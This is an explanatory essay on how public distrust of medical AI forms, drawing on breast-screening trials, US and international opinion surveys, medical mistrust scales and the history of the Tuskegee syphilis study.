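# Public distrust of medical AI: how it forms and whether it can be addressed honestly

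## What medical AI decides, and what it means to trust or distrust it

Public distrust of medical AI means that patients and the wider public expect the software their doctors, hospitals and insurers use to fail them or work against their interests. Medical AI is software that learns from data and is used in health care to diagnose, predict, advise, write records or decide coverage. Older medical software followed rules that programmers wrote, whereas medical AI derives its rules from examples, such as large collections of past scans, and often nobody can put those rules into plain words. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had cleared 1,016 AI devices for clinical use by September 2024, according to *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai and colleagues, 2025).

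Research on public attitudes to these tools is new. Godinho Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, searched four databases for studies from 2022 to 2024 and included 41. An earlier review, covering the decade before, included only eight. Fifteen of the 41 come from the United States and eight from China, and 33 are purely quantitative. Godinho Nascimento and colleagues did not grade the studies' quality, so their review is a better guide to what researchers have asked than to which answers are right.

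### Where patients meet it

Some of the strongest evidence for medical AI comes from scan reading. In British breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer. In November 2026, researchers from Cambridge and Warwick began a trial called EDITH to test whether software can do some of this reading (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua, 2026). The trial will cost £10 million and include nearly 700,000 women over three years (*England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, CNA, 2026).

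The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains the trial's design to the women taking part. Each woman is randomly assigned to one of three groups. In the first, two experts read her mammogram without AI. In the second, one expert reads it and the software then looks for cancers the expert may have missed. In the third, the software first rates the likelihood of cancer, then one expert checks the images it rates low and two check those it rates high. The National Health Service (NHS) operates the tool, and a private company hosts the images while the software reads them. If the software and a lone reader both miss a tumour, the woman is diagnosed later. If the software flags harmless tissue, she faces a recall, some worry and a very small extra dose of radiation.

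EDITH follows a Swedish trial, MASAI, which randomised 105,934 women. Its main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and which a reader may have overlooked. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This result showed that AI-supported reading was no worse than reading by two radiologists, which the trial was designed to test. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

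Hospitals also use medical AI to predict which patients are about to get worse. It is commonly used to predict sepsis, the body's runaway reaction to an infection, which can kill quickly if staff miss it. Sagona and colleagues cite a study of one such early-warning system in which emergency physicians worried that the software gave too much weight to blood samples. Some said they would trust it more if someone told them about cases it had caught and they had missed. Patients usually don't know that such a system is running, but they may be harmed if it fails to warn staff. False alarms also take staff time away from other patients.

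An AI scribe, operated by the clinic or hospital, records the doctor's conversation with the patient and drafts the notes. If it writes down a wrong dose or invents a symptom, the error can stay in the record and mislead the next doctor. A scribe can also do harm when its transcript is accurate. Sagona and colleagues point out that in US states with restrictive abortion laws, a doctor may avoid discussing some options with a pregnant patient because the software is recording.

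Patients use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly, so they may act on a bad answer that no clinician has checked. The operator is the company that runs the service. Eight of the 41 studies in the scoping review concerned chatbots for medical use.

Insurers use software to process claims, and they may gain from its errors. A hospital that misses a cancer has failed at its purpose, but an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim saves money unless the patient challenges the refusal. The families of two elderly patients who died have sued the American insurer UnitedHealthcare. According to Sagona and colleagues, the families allege that the company relied on an AI tool with a 90% error rate to refuse medically necessary care, and that it kept the tool because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. These are the plaintiffs' claims, not a court's findings.

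### Trust, reliance and distrust

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to someone or something because one expects it both to be competent and to act in one's interest. *Before and beyond trust* (2021) draws on the philosopher Annette Baier for a similar definition, in which one person trusts another to do a particular thing when she believes the other has the skill to do it and bears her goodwill.

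Relying on a system means acting on its output, with or without trusting it. *Between map and maze* (Piehl, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 82 papers on health professionals' trust in AI, describes people who distrust a system but rely on it because they have no alternative. Patients often rely on medical AI without knowing it. A woman in the EDITH trial does not learn which group she is in, so she acts on her result without knowing whether AI was used. High use of a tool is therefore poor evidence that people trust it.

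Distrust is the expectation that a particular tool, person or institution will fail people or act against their interests. It differs from a lack of trust, since someone who has never heard of AI scribes neither trusts nor distrusts them. *Distrust within protected area and natural resource management* quotes Lewicki and colleagues' definition of distrust as "confident negative expectations regarding another's conduct".

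Medical mistrust is a broader suspicion of medicine and its institutions that members of a badly treated group often share. Shukla, Schilt-Solberg and Gibson-Scipio (2025), in *Medical Mistrust*, reviewed 95 articles on US populations and identified four strands: suspicion of a clinician's motives, lack of confidence in hospitals, insurers and drug companies, fear of exploitation, and doubt about the treatments themselves. They also argue that mistrust is not the low end of a trust scale, since trust questionnaires do not usually cover suspicion.

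Researchers do not distinguish "mistrust" from "distrust" consistently. Godinho Nascimento and colleagues use mistrust for general apprehension and distrust for something narrower, which often grows out of a bad experience, either one's own or a family member's. Kuhlemeier, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Development and psychometric validation of a multidimensional institutional trustworthiness scale*, trace distrust largely to misinformation and mistrust to historical oppression, though within a few lines they describe mistrust both as more individual and as more diffuse. *Racial Climate on Willingness to Participate in Clinical Research* (2025) separates the two by severity, defining mistrust as the belief that someone will not act in one's interest and distrust as the expectation of actual harm. Piehl and colleagues could not tell from their 82 papers whether the two words differ in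 meaning. The usage here is close to that of Godinho Nascimento and colleagues. Distrust has a particular object, and medical mistrust is general suspicion, whatever its cause.

Trustworthiness, finally, means that whoever is asking for trust is competent, honest and committed to the people affected, whether or not those people believe it. Kuhlemeier and colleagues instead treat an institution's trustworthiness as a set of beliefs that a population holds about it. That works for a questionnaire, but it leaves no way to say that a population has overestimated or underestimated an institution.

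### What a tool can have and what only people can

Social scientists commonly describe trust in terms of competence, benevolence and integrity. *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* applies these qualities to doctors. A patient sees competence in a doctor who seems capable and professional, benevolence in one who cares about her health and personal interests, and integrity in one who is truthful and careful with what she confides.

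Software can be competent, and researchers can test its competence without understanding how it works. They can try it on scans with known outcomes, or run a trial like MASAI and count the cancers. Sagona and colleagues compare such software with acetaminophen, a painkiller whose exact mechanism is still unclear and whose safety is judged from trials and decades of use.

Benevolence and integrity are different, because only the people around the software can care about the patient or make promises and keep or break them. In a well-known case, which Sagona and colleagues take from work by Obermeyer and colleagues, an American risk-prediction tool gave Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients and so steered extra help away from them. The software had learned to predict health care costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients even when they were sicker. The software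 may have been competent at predicting costs, but the people who used cost as a measure of need were at fault. Choosing a better target reduces the bias.

Philosophers disagree about whether one can trust a tool at all. DeCamp and Tilburt, whom Piehl and colleagues cite, hold that people can only rely on AI, not trust it, and should distrust it. Starke and colleagues take a middle position, that a patient can trust a system indirectly because she trusts the people who develop and regulate it. Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022) adopt this position in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*. Kelp and Simion go further. On their account, which *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) discusses, something is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet its obligations. They hold that an AI system has obligations that come from its function, so it can be trustworthy without goodwill.

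Their account fits a scan reader well, since finding cancer is both the software's function and what the patient wants. It fits a claims tool less well. If an insurer designed one to cut payments and it did so reliably, the tool would be doing what its designers intended, but the policyholder would still have no reason to rely on it. The indirect view is more useful to a patient, because she needs to know whose interests the operator serves as well as whether the tool works. Researchers have mostly asked whether the tool works. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (2023) summarises a review by Glikson and Woolley, which found that research on trust in AI of all kinds had dealt almost entirely with competence, especially reliability.

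### Whom or what a person distrusts

When a patient encounters medical AI, she is also dealing with the people and organizations that built, chose and approved it, mostly without seeing them. She may trust some and distrust others. Kuhlemeier and colleagues note that Americans have far more confidence in their clinicians than in the health care system. *Racial Climate on Willingness to Participate in Clinical Research* describes a study by Durant and colleagues in which Black participants distrusted medical research in general more than white participants did, even where the two groups distrusted their own doctors about equally.

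A woman in the United States who tells her mammography clinic that she distrusts medical AI could mean several things. She may think the software misses cancers in breasts like hers. She may think the software works but expect the radiologist to accept its low-risk ratings without checking the scans carefully. She may suspect the hospital of buying the tool to screen more women each day, or her insurer of planning to use a low score as grounds for refusing a follow-up scan. She may believe that the developer tested its product on women unlike her and hid the poor results. Or she may expect companies to behave this way, and distrust the regulator for clearing their products without careful review.

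The MASAI results are relevant to her worry about the software and, because radiologists worked alongside it, partly to her worry about the radiologist. They don't address her worry about the insurer. The insurer's record of refusals and successful appeals would be much more useful for that. A clinic that gives her an accuracy figure without asking what she meant may well answer the wrong question. In its information sheet, the EDITH team invites women who opt out of AI to explain why.

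Most studies have looked at trust in the technology. Of the 41 in the scoping review, 28 looked at trust in the algorithm and seven at trust in the software people interact with, such as a chatbot. Four looked at trust in the people involved and three at trust in organisations. Only 20 studies defined trust, and only ten named its dimensions. Deciding which papers belonged in the review was also hard. In a practice round, two reviewers screening titles and abstracts reached a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

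### Matching trust to trustworthiness

Trust and trustworthiness can vary independently. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observes that deceivers often win trust and honest people often fail to get it. Trust and trustworthiness combine to give four cases, in which "it" means a tool together with the people who operate it.

| | It is trustworthy | It is not trustworthy |
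|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Well-placed trust: they get the benefit | Misplaced trust: they expose themselves to harm |
| **People distrust it** | Misplaced distrust: they may forgo the benefit | Well-placed distrust: they protect themselves |

As the table shows, raising trust across the board helps patients only when their tools deserve it, and harms them otherwise. This is the problem with treating low trust as the problem and more trust as the cure, as hospitals, developers and governments often do. If the families suing UnitedHealthcare are right, more trust would have made matters worse, because even fewer people would have appealed. The better aim is for trust to match what each tool deserves, which can happen if people change their minds or if operators change their tools and conduct.

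The harm from misplaced distrust depends on what a person does to avoid AI. A woman who opts out of AI in EDITH before her appointment still has two experts read her mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which was designed only to show that AI was no worse, reading with AI and standard reading differed by about one interval cancer per 4,800 women, so she gives up little. A woman who stays away from screening because she has heard that it uses AI gives up much more, since British breast screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year.

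Piehl and colleagues object to all talk of "appropriate" trust because somebody has to decide what is appropriate, and researchers rarely say who. They add that trustworthiness does not exist apart from the people who assess it. Their concern about who decides is serious, because the organisations best placed to measure a tool are usually the ones that sell it or have bought it, and they have reason to treat any shortfall in trust as the public's mistake. Still, some judgements about a tool can be right or wrong, since whether it misses tumours does not depend on anyone's opinion. But the objection does rule out letting the operator settle the matter alone, especially the question of whether the operator is committed to the people affected, who may know things about its conduct that accuracy tests do not measure.

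A patient's distrust is warranted when the evidence she has supports it, given what she stands to lose, even if the tool later proves sound. The table also makes things look more uniform than they are. EDITH will measure how well each AI system works for different groups of women, and the results may differ. A tool that reads some women's scans well and others' badly deserves trust from the first group and distrust from the second, and a single figure for public trust would hide that difference.

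## What surveys show about distrust of medical AI

People can distrust many different things about medical AI, so a survey that asks about "AI in health care" as a whole measures distrust only roughly. The most detailed recent evidence on American opinion comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. It surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, asked about particular tasks, and published the results in August and October.

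Pew recruits its panel by writing to a random sample of home addresses, so its results represent the population better than those of a poll that anyone can join online. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points and says that 86% of invited panel members took part. The response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew weights the answers to match the make-up of the population, but people who distrust institutions may be less willing to join a panel, and weighting can only partly correct for that.

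### From translation to insurance claims

Pew asked people whether they would accept AI working alone, accept it only if a human reviewed the result, or want no AI at all for each of eight health care tasks. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that the answers varied widely with the task. Translation for patients had the most support, with 26% willing to let AI do it alone, 52% wanting human review and 12% wanting no AI. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reported that more than half were open to AI that analyses scans and lab tests if a professional supervises it.

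Support was lower for making a diagnosis, and few people would let AI do that alone. Support was lowest for deciding insurance claims, where 46% wanted no AI and only 5% would let it decide alone. Roughly four in ten adults would accept some role for AI in claims, nearly all of them only if a person reviews the decision. That share was between 39% and 45% among Black, White and Hispanic adults, and 65% among Asian adults.

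The gap between attitudes to AI analysing scans and AI making diagnoses is a little odd, since software that marks a likely tumour has already done much of the diagnosing. People may be reacting to who decides, because "analysing" a scan suggests that a doctor will interpret the result, while "making" a diagnosis suggests that the software makes the final decision.

The low support for claims software fits what people think of insurers. At least half of adults have little or no confidence in how insurance companies, AI companies and the government handle AI in health care, according to a local news summary, *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). Confidence in doctors is higher, with 26% of adults having high confidence in them, 34% some and 25% little or none. These answers make it likely that a more accurate tool alone would not win people over, though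 they don't prove that people reject claims software because they distrust insurers.

Pew also asked how people would feel if their own provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. Most (60%) would be uncomfortable, 30% would be comfortable and 10% were unsure. Yet opinion on whether AI will improve patients' health was almost evenly split, with 37% expecting better results, 36% worse and 26% little difference. People were much more pessimistic about privacy and the relationship between patients and providers. On privacy, 51% expected AI to make health information less private and 8% expected an improvement. On the relationship, 47% expected harm and 10% a benefit. More people thought AI would improve access to care (31%) than make it worse (20%). Much of the discomfort therefore seems to concern confidentiality and the loss of a human relationship, which a trial that counts missed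 cancers doesn't address.

### Being told, and having a say

Most Americans want to know when AI is used in their care. In Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 72% of adults said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them. Among the half of the sample that Pew asked about particular tasks, about 81% thought a provider should tell them if AI analyses their scans or makes a diagnosis, 72% if it takes notes during an appointment, and 56% if it only schedules one. The question didn't mention drawbacks, such as a longer appointment or another form to sign, so it was easy to say yes. The ranking of the tasks is probably more reliable than the percentages. These answers don't show whether telling patients about a tool makes them trust it more.

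Many people don't know whether AI has been used in their medical care. Only 16% said that a provider had used it, 37% said that none had, and 46% weren't sure. Some of the 37% are probably mistaken, since hospitals rarely tell patients about systems such as sepsis alerts. Of those who said a provider had used AI, 22% said they understood very or extremely well how it was used.

Just over half of respondents (53%) also thought they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, and 17% thought they had a good deal. Most (63%) wanted more say, and 21% were comfortable with what they had.

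According to the Pew Research Center, 86% of White adults, 83% of Asian adults, 72% of Hispanic adults and 64% of Black adults wanted a provider to tell them if AI makes a diagnosis. The history of American medicine might lead one to expect a different pattern. Black and Hispanic adults were about twice as likely as White adults to answer "not sure". White adults were also the most likely to report having little or no say, at 60%, against 40% to 43% in the other groups. The wish to be told is therefore a poor measure of distrust, since some people may expect disclosure as ordinary good manners, while others who have learned to expect little from a hospital may doubt that being told would change anything.

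Attitudes toward medical AI differ by income. Among higher-income adults, 43% were comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, and 55% expected it to improve patients' health, compared with 22% and 25% of lower-income adults. Women were less comfortable than men (24% versus 36%). Asian adults and people with more education were generally more open to AI. Income and education are correlated with many other things, including how doctors and insurers have treated people in the past, so these gaps alone don't explain why someone distrusts a tool.

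### Whether distrust is growing

Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), an academic hospital, commissioned a poll of 1,007 adults in January 2026 and found that 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who believed that AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55% over the same period. The latest poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the ten-point fall in openness is unlikely to be chance.

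Angus Reid Forum USA's *Americans Skip the Bot Doc* (2026) describes a similar decline. In that study, the research firms Reach3 Insights and Rival Technologies found that trust in AI for health care fell from 52% in 2024 to 44%.

Pew found almost no change over a longer period. In its 2022 survey, 38% of adults expected AI to improve patients' health, 33% expected worse results and 27% expected little difference, according to Healthcare Dive. The 2026 figures are all within three points of these.

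Both findings can be true. Ohio State asked whether people were open to AI in their own care, while Pew asked how AI would affect patients' health in general. Someone can believe that a technology will help most people and still not want it used in their own care. The surveys' starting points also differ. Pew did not repeat its question between 2022 and 2026, so it would have missed any rise in optimism that peaked in 2024 and then reversed. Ravi Tripathi, Ohio State's chief health informatics officer, attributes the decline to the usual hype cycle and expects openness to recover within two to five years. His hospital has an interest in that forecast coming true, and two readings can't show whether a decline is temporary.

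Pew's average stayed stable even though some groups moved in opposite directions. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to make patients' health worse rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. That share also rose by 11 points among Hispanic adults and 12 points among Black adults. Among adults aged 65 and over, the share who expected better results rose by eight points to 42%.

A change in the answer options may explain why fewer men told Pew they were comfortable with AI in their own care in 2026 than in 2022. The Pew Research Center (2023) reported that 46% of men surveyed in 2022 were comfortable and 54% were uncomfortable. In 2026, only 36% were comfortable. But the earlier figures add up to 100%, so they include no men who were unsure, whereas 10% of all adults gave that answer in 2026. Some men who would have picked "comfortable" in 2022 may have said they were unsure in 2026. The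 share of all adults who were uncomfortable was about six in ten both times.

### Hospital patients in 43 countries

Most surveys of this kind cover a single country. The largest exception is *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. These patients were more positive than Americans are in Pew's surveys. About 58% had a favourable view of AI in medicine, 10% had an unfavourable one and the rest were neutral. Trust was lower when more was at stake, with 49% having much or very much trust in AI to give them health information and 42% trusting it that much with vital decisions.

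Busch and colleagues also asked patients who should make a diagnosis. Most (72.9%) wanted AI and physicians to work together, with the physician making the final decision. Only 6.6% wanted physicians to work without AI, and 4.4% wanted AI to work alone. In another question, 70% preferred an accurate tool whose reasoning they could follow to a more accurate one whose reasoning they couldn't. They were accepting some extra errors in return for an explanation, but the question was hypothetical and they didn't know how many.

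Hospital staff gave the questionnaire to whoever was present and willing, and half of the answers came from radiology departments. Patients who volunteer to fill in a hospital's questionnaire probably trust hospitals more than people who stay away, so the 58% can't be taken as world opinion and the data can't be used to rank countries. The finding that patients want a physician to make the final decision is more reliable. Support ranged from 67% of patients in Asia to 80% in Australia, and the Pew panel, which was recruited differently, also preferred human review. These preferences don't show whether human reviewers catch the software's errors.

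### What each question measures

Surveys often report comfort, trust, intention and behaviour as if they were the same thing. Comfort is a feeling about a situation, often an imagined one. A patient can be uncomfortable about a general anaesthetic and still trust the anaesthetist. A stated intention is her prediction of what she would do, and she may act differently.

| What people reported | Kind of measure | Source | Share of US adults |
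|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable if their provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment | Comfort | Yam and colleagues | 30% |
| Expect AI to improve patients' health | Expectation | Yam and colleagues | 37% |
| Open to AI as part of their care | Closest to intention | Ohio State Wexner Medical Center | 42% |
| Trust AI in health care | Trust | Angus Reid Forum USA | 44% |
| Use chatbots for at least one health reason | Behaviour | Kikuchi and colleagues | 34% |
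| Have relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional | Behaviour | Ohio State Wexner Medical Center | 51% |

Even the behaviour in the table is only what people remember and are willing to report. Records of what people do would be better evidence. The EDITH breast screening trial, for example, could show how many women opt out of AI when they have a real appointment and an easy way to refuse.

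Small changes in a survey question can change the results a lot. Only 5% of Pew's respondents would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and about 40% would accept some role for it. In March 2025, YouGov's *Are Americans ready to trust AI with their health insurance* found that 30% of insured Americans trust AI to evaluate and approve claims, but the question didn't specify whether a person would check the result. A journalist could accurately report any of these three numbers as public support for AI in claims.

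Answers also depend on whether a question describes a real tool. TUN's *Most Patients Trust Doctors Over AI, but Welcome Cancer-Detecting Tech* reports on two nationally representative surveys in which people trusted doctors far more than AI with health decisions. When researchers showed participants a tool that helps detect early signs of cervical cancer, they were more hopeful. The example may have corrected an exaggerated fear of AI, or the researchers may have chosen an attractive example, with a serious disease, an early warning and a doctor still in charge. An example of insurance claims software might well have had the opposite effect.

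Comparisons between patients and doctors have the same weakness. Thompson (November 2026) reported in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* that most Americans were comfortable with AI weighing in on their care as long as human oversight remained, and that doctors were more reluctant. Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* draws the opposite conclusion by comparing Ohio State's poll with one by the American Medical Association. In the association's survey, 81% of physicians used AI for work such as keeping up with research and records, about double the 2023 share, and about 40% were both excited and worried about it. These physicians were describing tools they operate themselves, mostly for paperwork and reading. They could be enthusiastic about those tools and still be wary of software that takes part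 in clinical decisions, for which they may be held responsible.

Patients are less wary of AI when a survey question describes it as "weighing in" under oversight than when the question says a provider "relied on" it. Most still consider some tasks off limits for AI. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, found that 62.9% would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines.

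### Why people use what they distrust

Chatbot use has grown while openness to medical AI has, on some measures, fallen. In August 2024, 33% of US adults had ever used a chatbot, and in June 2026, 51% used one, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). The real growth is probably larger than these figures show, because Pew changed the question from "have you ever used" to "do you ever use", which leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and gave up.

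The trend in health use is harder to measure. In October 2025 Pew found that 22% of adults got health information from chatbots, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*, and in June 2026, 34% used them for health. But the later survey asked about eight specific reasons, such as understanding lab results, which may have reminded people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. Ohio State's 51% is higher still, perhaps because some respondents counted the AI summaries above search results. Angus Reid Forum USA reports that only 14% use AI for health and that adoption has declined. The probability-based surveys point to wide use, and the 14% is inconsistent with them.

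People who worry about AI use it less. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 21% of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited. But many worried people still use them, and young adults also combine use with worry. Adults under 50 are among the most likely to use chatbots for health, and younger adults are more likely to use them for emotional support. Yet 49% of those under 30 think chatbots do more harm than good to people who use them for loneliness.

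Much of this use has little to do with trust. When Pew asked why people turn to chatbots for health, 28% of all adults said they wanted information quickly, 22% said chatbots were cheap or free, and 18% wanted to ask about something they were uncomfortable discussing. A person who can't afford an appointment, or can't get one for three weeks, may consult a chatbot despite having doubts about it because the alternative is to do nothing. In Ohio State's poll, 62% used AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care. In the Pew survey, 95% of those who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, but only 29% would be very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with one.

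The two kinds of question also concern different tools. A person chooses to open a chatbot, and she can rephrase her question or ignore the answer. Hospitals choose their own software, often without telling patients, who may have no way to refuse it. Someone can consistently use chatbots freely and be uncomfortable with hospital software, especially if she is among the 53% who feel they have little or no say.

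Experience may also be lowering trust directly, as people who use chatbots more see more of their mistakes. Tripathi similarly thinks people are learning what AI can and can't do. In the cervical cancer surveys, however, a brief introduction to one tool made people more positive. Neither explanation has strong support yet, because the polls that show the trends don't follow the same people before and after they start using AI.

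## How distrust of medicine carries over to its AI

Most patients formed an opinion of doctors, hospitals and insurers long before any of these used AI. When asked about software they have never seen, they may have little else to judge it by. The best-studied opinion of this kind is medical mistrust, a general suspicion of medicine.

### How researchers measure medical mistrust

The Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale is one of two questionnaires that researchers commonly use to measure medical mistrust. Thompson developed it to study breast cancer screening among Black and Latina women, according to *Measuring research mistrust in adolescents and adults*. People rate 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and researchers add up the ratings. Totals run from 12 to 60, and a higher total means more mistrust.

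*Medical Mistrust Among Black Patients with Serious Illness* (Cueva, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) lists the statements in full, in three parts. Six are about suspicion, for example that "people of my ethnic group should be suspicious of modern medicine", or that doctors treat them like guinea pigs. Three are about disparities, such as whether hospitals give all ethnic groups the same kind of care. The last three, on lack of support, cover whether doctors hide information from the respondent's group, have its best interests in mind, and have treated the respondent unfairly because of ethnicity. Four of the 12 statements are favourable to medicine, so researchers reverse their scores before adding up the total.

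Because the statement about unfair treatment is about an event and the others are about opinions, the total score partly measures what has happened to a person. If researchers then find that people who have experienced discrimination score higher, that is partly because unfair treatment already counts toward the score.

LaVeist's Medical Mistrust Index is about health care organisations and doesn't mention ethnicity. The full version has 17 statements, and Anderson and Cintron (2025) used a seven-statement version in *Pilot evaluation of the Health Organization and System Trustworthiness scale*. People rate how far they agree that health care organisations deceive patients, cover up mistakes, care more about money than people, fail to keep information private, make frequent errors and don't always know what they are doing, and that people had better be cautious with them. Neither version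 mentions AI, but several of these statements match people's worries about it, especially those about privacy and money.

Hall, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Predictors of Medical Mistrust*, gave both questionnaires to 200 cancer patients in Philadelphia. The two scores had a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both put the patients in exactly the same order. The scores therefore share about 28% of their variation, which is the square of the correlation. Some of the rest is random error, since no questionnaire gives perfectly consistent answers, but many patients were wary in one way and much less so in the other. A patient may expect a hospital to put money first without expecting it to treat her ethnic group worse than others, or the reverse.

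The two kinds of mistrust also occurred in different people. On the Medical Mistrust Index, 14% of White, 21% of Hispanic and 32% of Black patients were unsure or highly mistrustful. When Hall and colleagues adjusted for education and cancer stage, the racial difference was no longer statistically significant, but less-educated patients still scored higher. The racial difference on the group-based scale remained after adjustment. A hospital would therefore learn different things from the two questionnaires about why its patients distrust a piece of software.

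Scores on the group-based scale also vary considerably between patient groups. Cueva and colleagues surveyed 72 seriously ill Black patients, most of them poor, in a Seattle hospital. For *Understanding Black Women's Lived Experiences of Medical Mistrust and Trust*, Coker, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) surveyed 255 Black women in a Florida county about reproductive care. *Black parents' views and understanding of prenatal genetic testing* covers Black parents in the United Kingdom. Dividing each total score by 12 gives the average answer per statement, where 3 is the midpoint between disagreement and agreement.

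| Source | Who answered | Average answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | Cancer patients of all ethnic groups, Philadelphia | 2.1 |
| Coker and colleagues | Black women, Florida | 2.7 |
| Cueva and colleagues | Seriously ill Black patients, Seattle | 3.1 |
| *Black parents' views and understanding of prenatal genetic testing* | Black parents, United Kingdom | 3.2 |

Cueva and colleagues describe their patients' mistrust as high, but the average answer was almost exactly neutral. Some patients must have mistrusted medicine strongly and others hardly at all. The scale is better for comparing people than for judging whether their mistrust is high.

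Researchers also disagree about whether it has three parts. Coker and colleagues' data fitted the original three. In *The potential mediating role of depression on medical mistrust*, a study of Black adults, the answers fell into two groups, one for the eight statements expressing mistrust and one for the four expressing trust. This split may only reflect the wording, since people often answer favourable and unfavourable statements differently. But it also fits Shukla and colleagues' view that mistrust differs from low trust.

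### The Tuskegee syphilis study

The most famous explanation for medical mistrust among Black Americans is a study of untreated syphilis that the US Public Health Service ran in Alabama from 1932 to 1972. According to Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, the researchers followed 399 Black men with syphilis to see how the disease progressed, and withheld treatment even after an effective one became available. Many of the men were poor and did not know their diagnosis, and they believed they were getting free medical care. The study was known among doctors. As *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* recounts, the researchers published findings during the study, which stopped only after a newspaper exposed it in 1972. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. The National Academies' *Historical Roots of Medical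 Mistrust* (2025) notes that the study's usual name, the Tuskegee study, misrepresents the Tuskegee Institute's role.

Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, tried to measure how the 1972 exposure of the Tuskegee study affected people who had not been in it. They reasoned that if the news drove Black men away from doctors, visits should have fallen after 1972, more among older Black men than among other groups, and most of all near Macon County, where the study took place. They found this pattern, along with higher mortality. They estimated that life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years for Black men, which accounts for about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

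Alsan and Wanamaker's estimate assumes that nothing else affected older Black men in the same region at the same time. Aaron Carroll gave three reasons for doubt in The New York Times' *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (2016). The effect appeared in Black men but not in Black women, who presumably heard the same news. The area around Macon County is almost exactly the Deep South, where care for Black patients may have been worse for many other reasons. And fewer visits to doctors could mean doctors and hospitals were turning Black men away. Alsan and Wanamaker suggest that childbirth kept women in contact with medicine, which preserved some of their trust. They also replied that they do not attribute the whole gap to one event.

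Their evidence on mistrust is thinner than their evidence on doctor visits and deaths. The survey questions they used were asked only in 1998, according to The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men's health*, so they have no measure of mistrust from before 1972 for comparison. Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, re-examined the analysis and concluded that its statistical methods were faulty and that it gives no credible evidence of a rise in deaths. The 1972 disclosure may well have harmed Black men's health, but the 1.5-year estimate is disputed.

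### Present treatment

Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist (2005), in *The legacy of Tuskegee and trust in medical care*, found that knowing about the syphilis study did not predict mistrust of medical care. It should have if the study were the main source of mistrust today. In their telephone survey of 277 Black and 101 white adults in Baltimore, Black and white respondents knew similar amounts about the study, but Black respondents were more mistrustful. Brandon and colleagues concluded that the difference probably comes from broader historical and personal experience.

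That was one small survey in one city, and history can influence people who know little about it. Shukla and colleagues describe mistrust passing down through families. One of Cueva and colleagues' patients grew up in a family that used home remedies and did not go to doctors, and he thought his brother might have survived colon cancer if he had seen a doctor in time. Children can learn to avoid doctors without learning why their grandparents did. When asked directly in interviews for *Medical Mistrust on Prostate Cancer Screening*, 90% of African American respondents named history as a root of mistrust.

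The evidence on age doesn't settle the matter either. Al-Hasan, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and ethnic differences in social determinants of health*, surveyed 833 people with liver cancer and found a wider gap in mistrust between Black and White patients over 65 than between younger ones. Older patients are more likely to remember 1972, but they have also had more years in which to be badly treated. Among Coker and colleagues' respondents in Florida, however, the younger women were more mistrustful.

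There is stronger evidence that how patients are treated now affects their trust. *Correlates of Patient Trust in Doctors* (Mundy, Judd and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 8,500 Black and White Americans aged 52 or older. Black respondents scored only 0.4 points lower than White respondents on a trust scale from 11 to 55. People who said they had faced discrimination while getting medical care scored 4.3 points lower than people who had not. Among Black respondents, 17% reported such discrimination, compared with 2% of White respondents. Once Mundy and colleagues took discrimination into account, the racial difference in trust disappeared.

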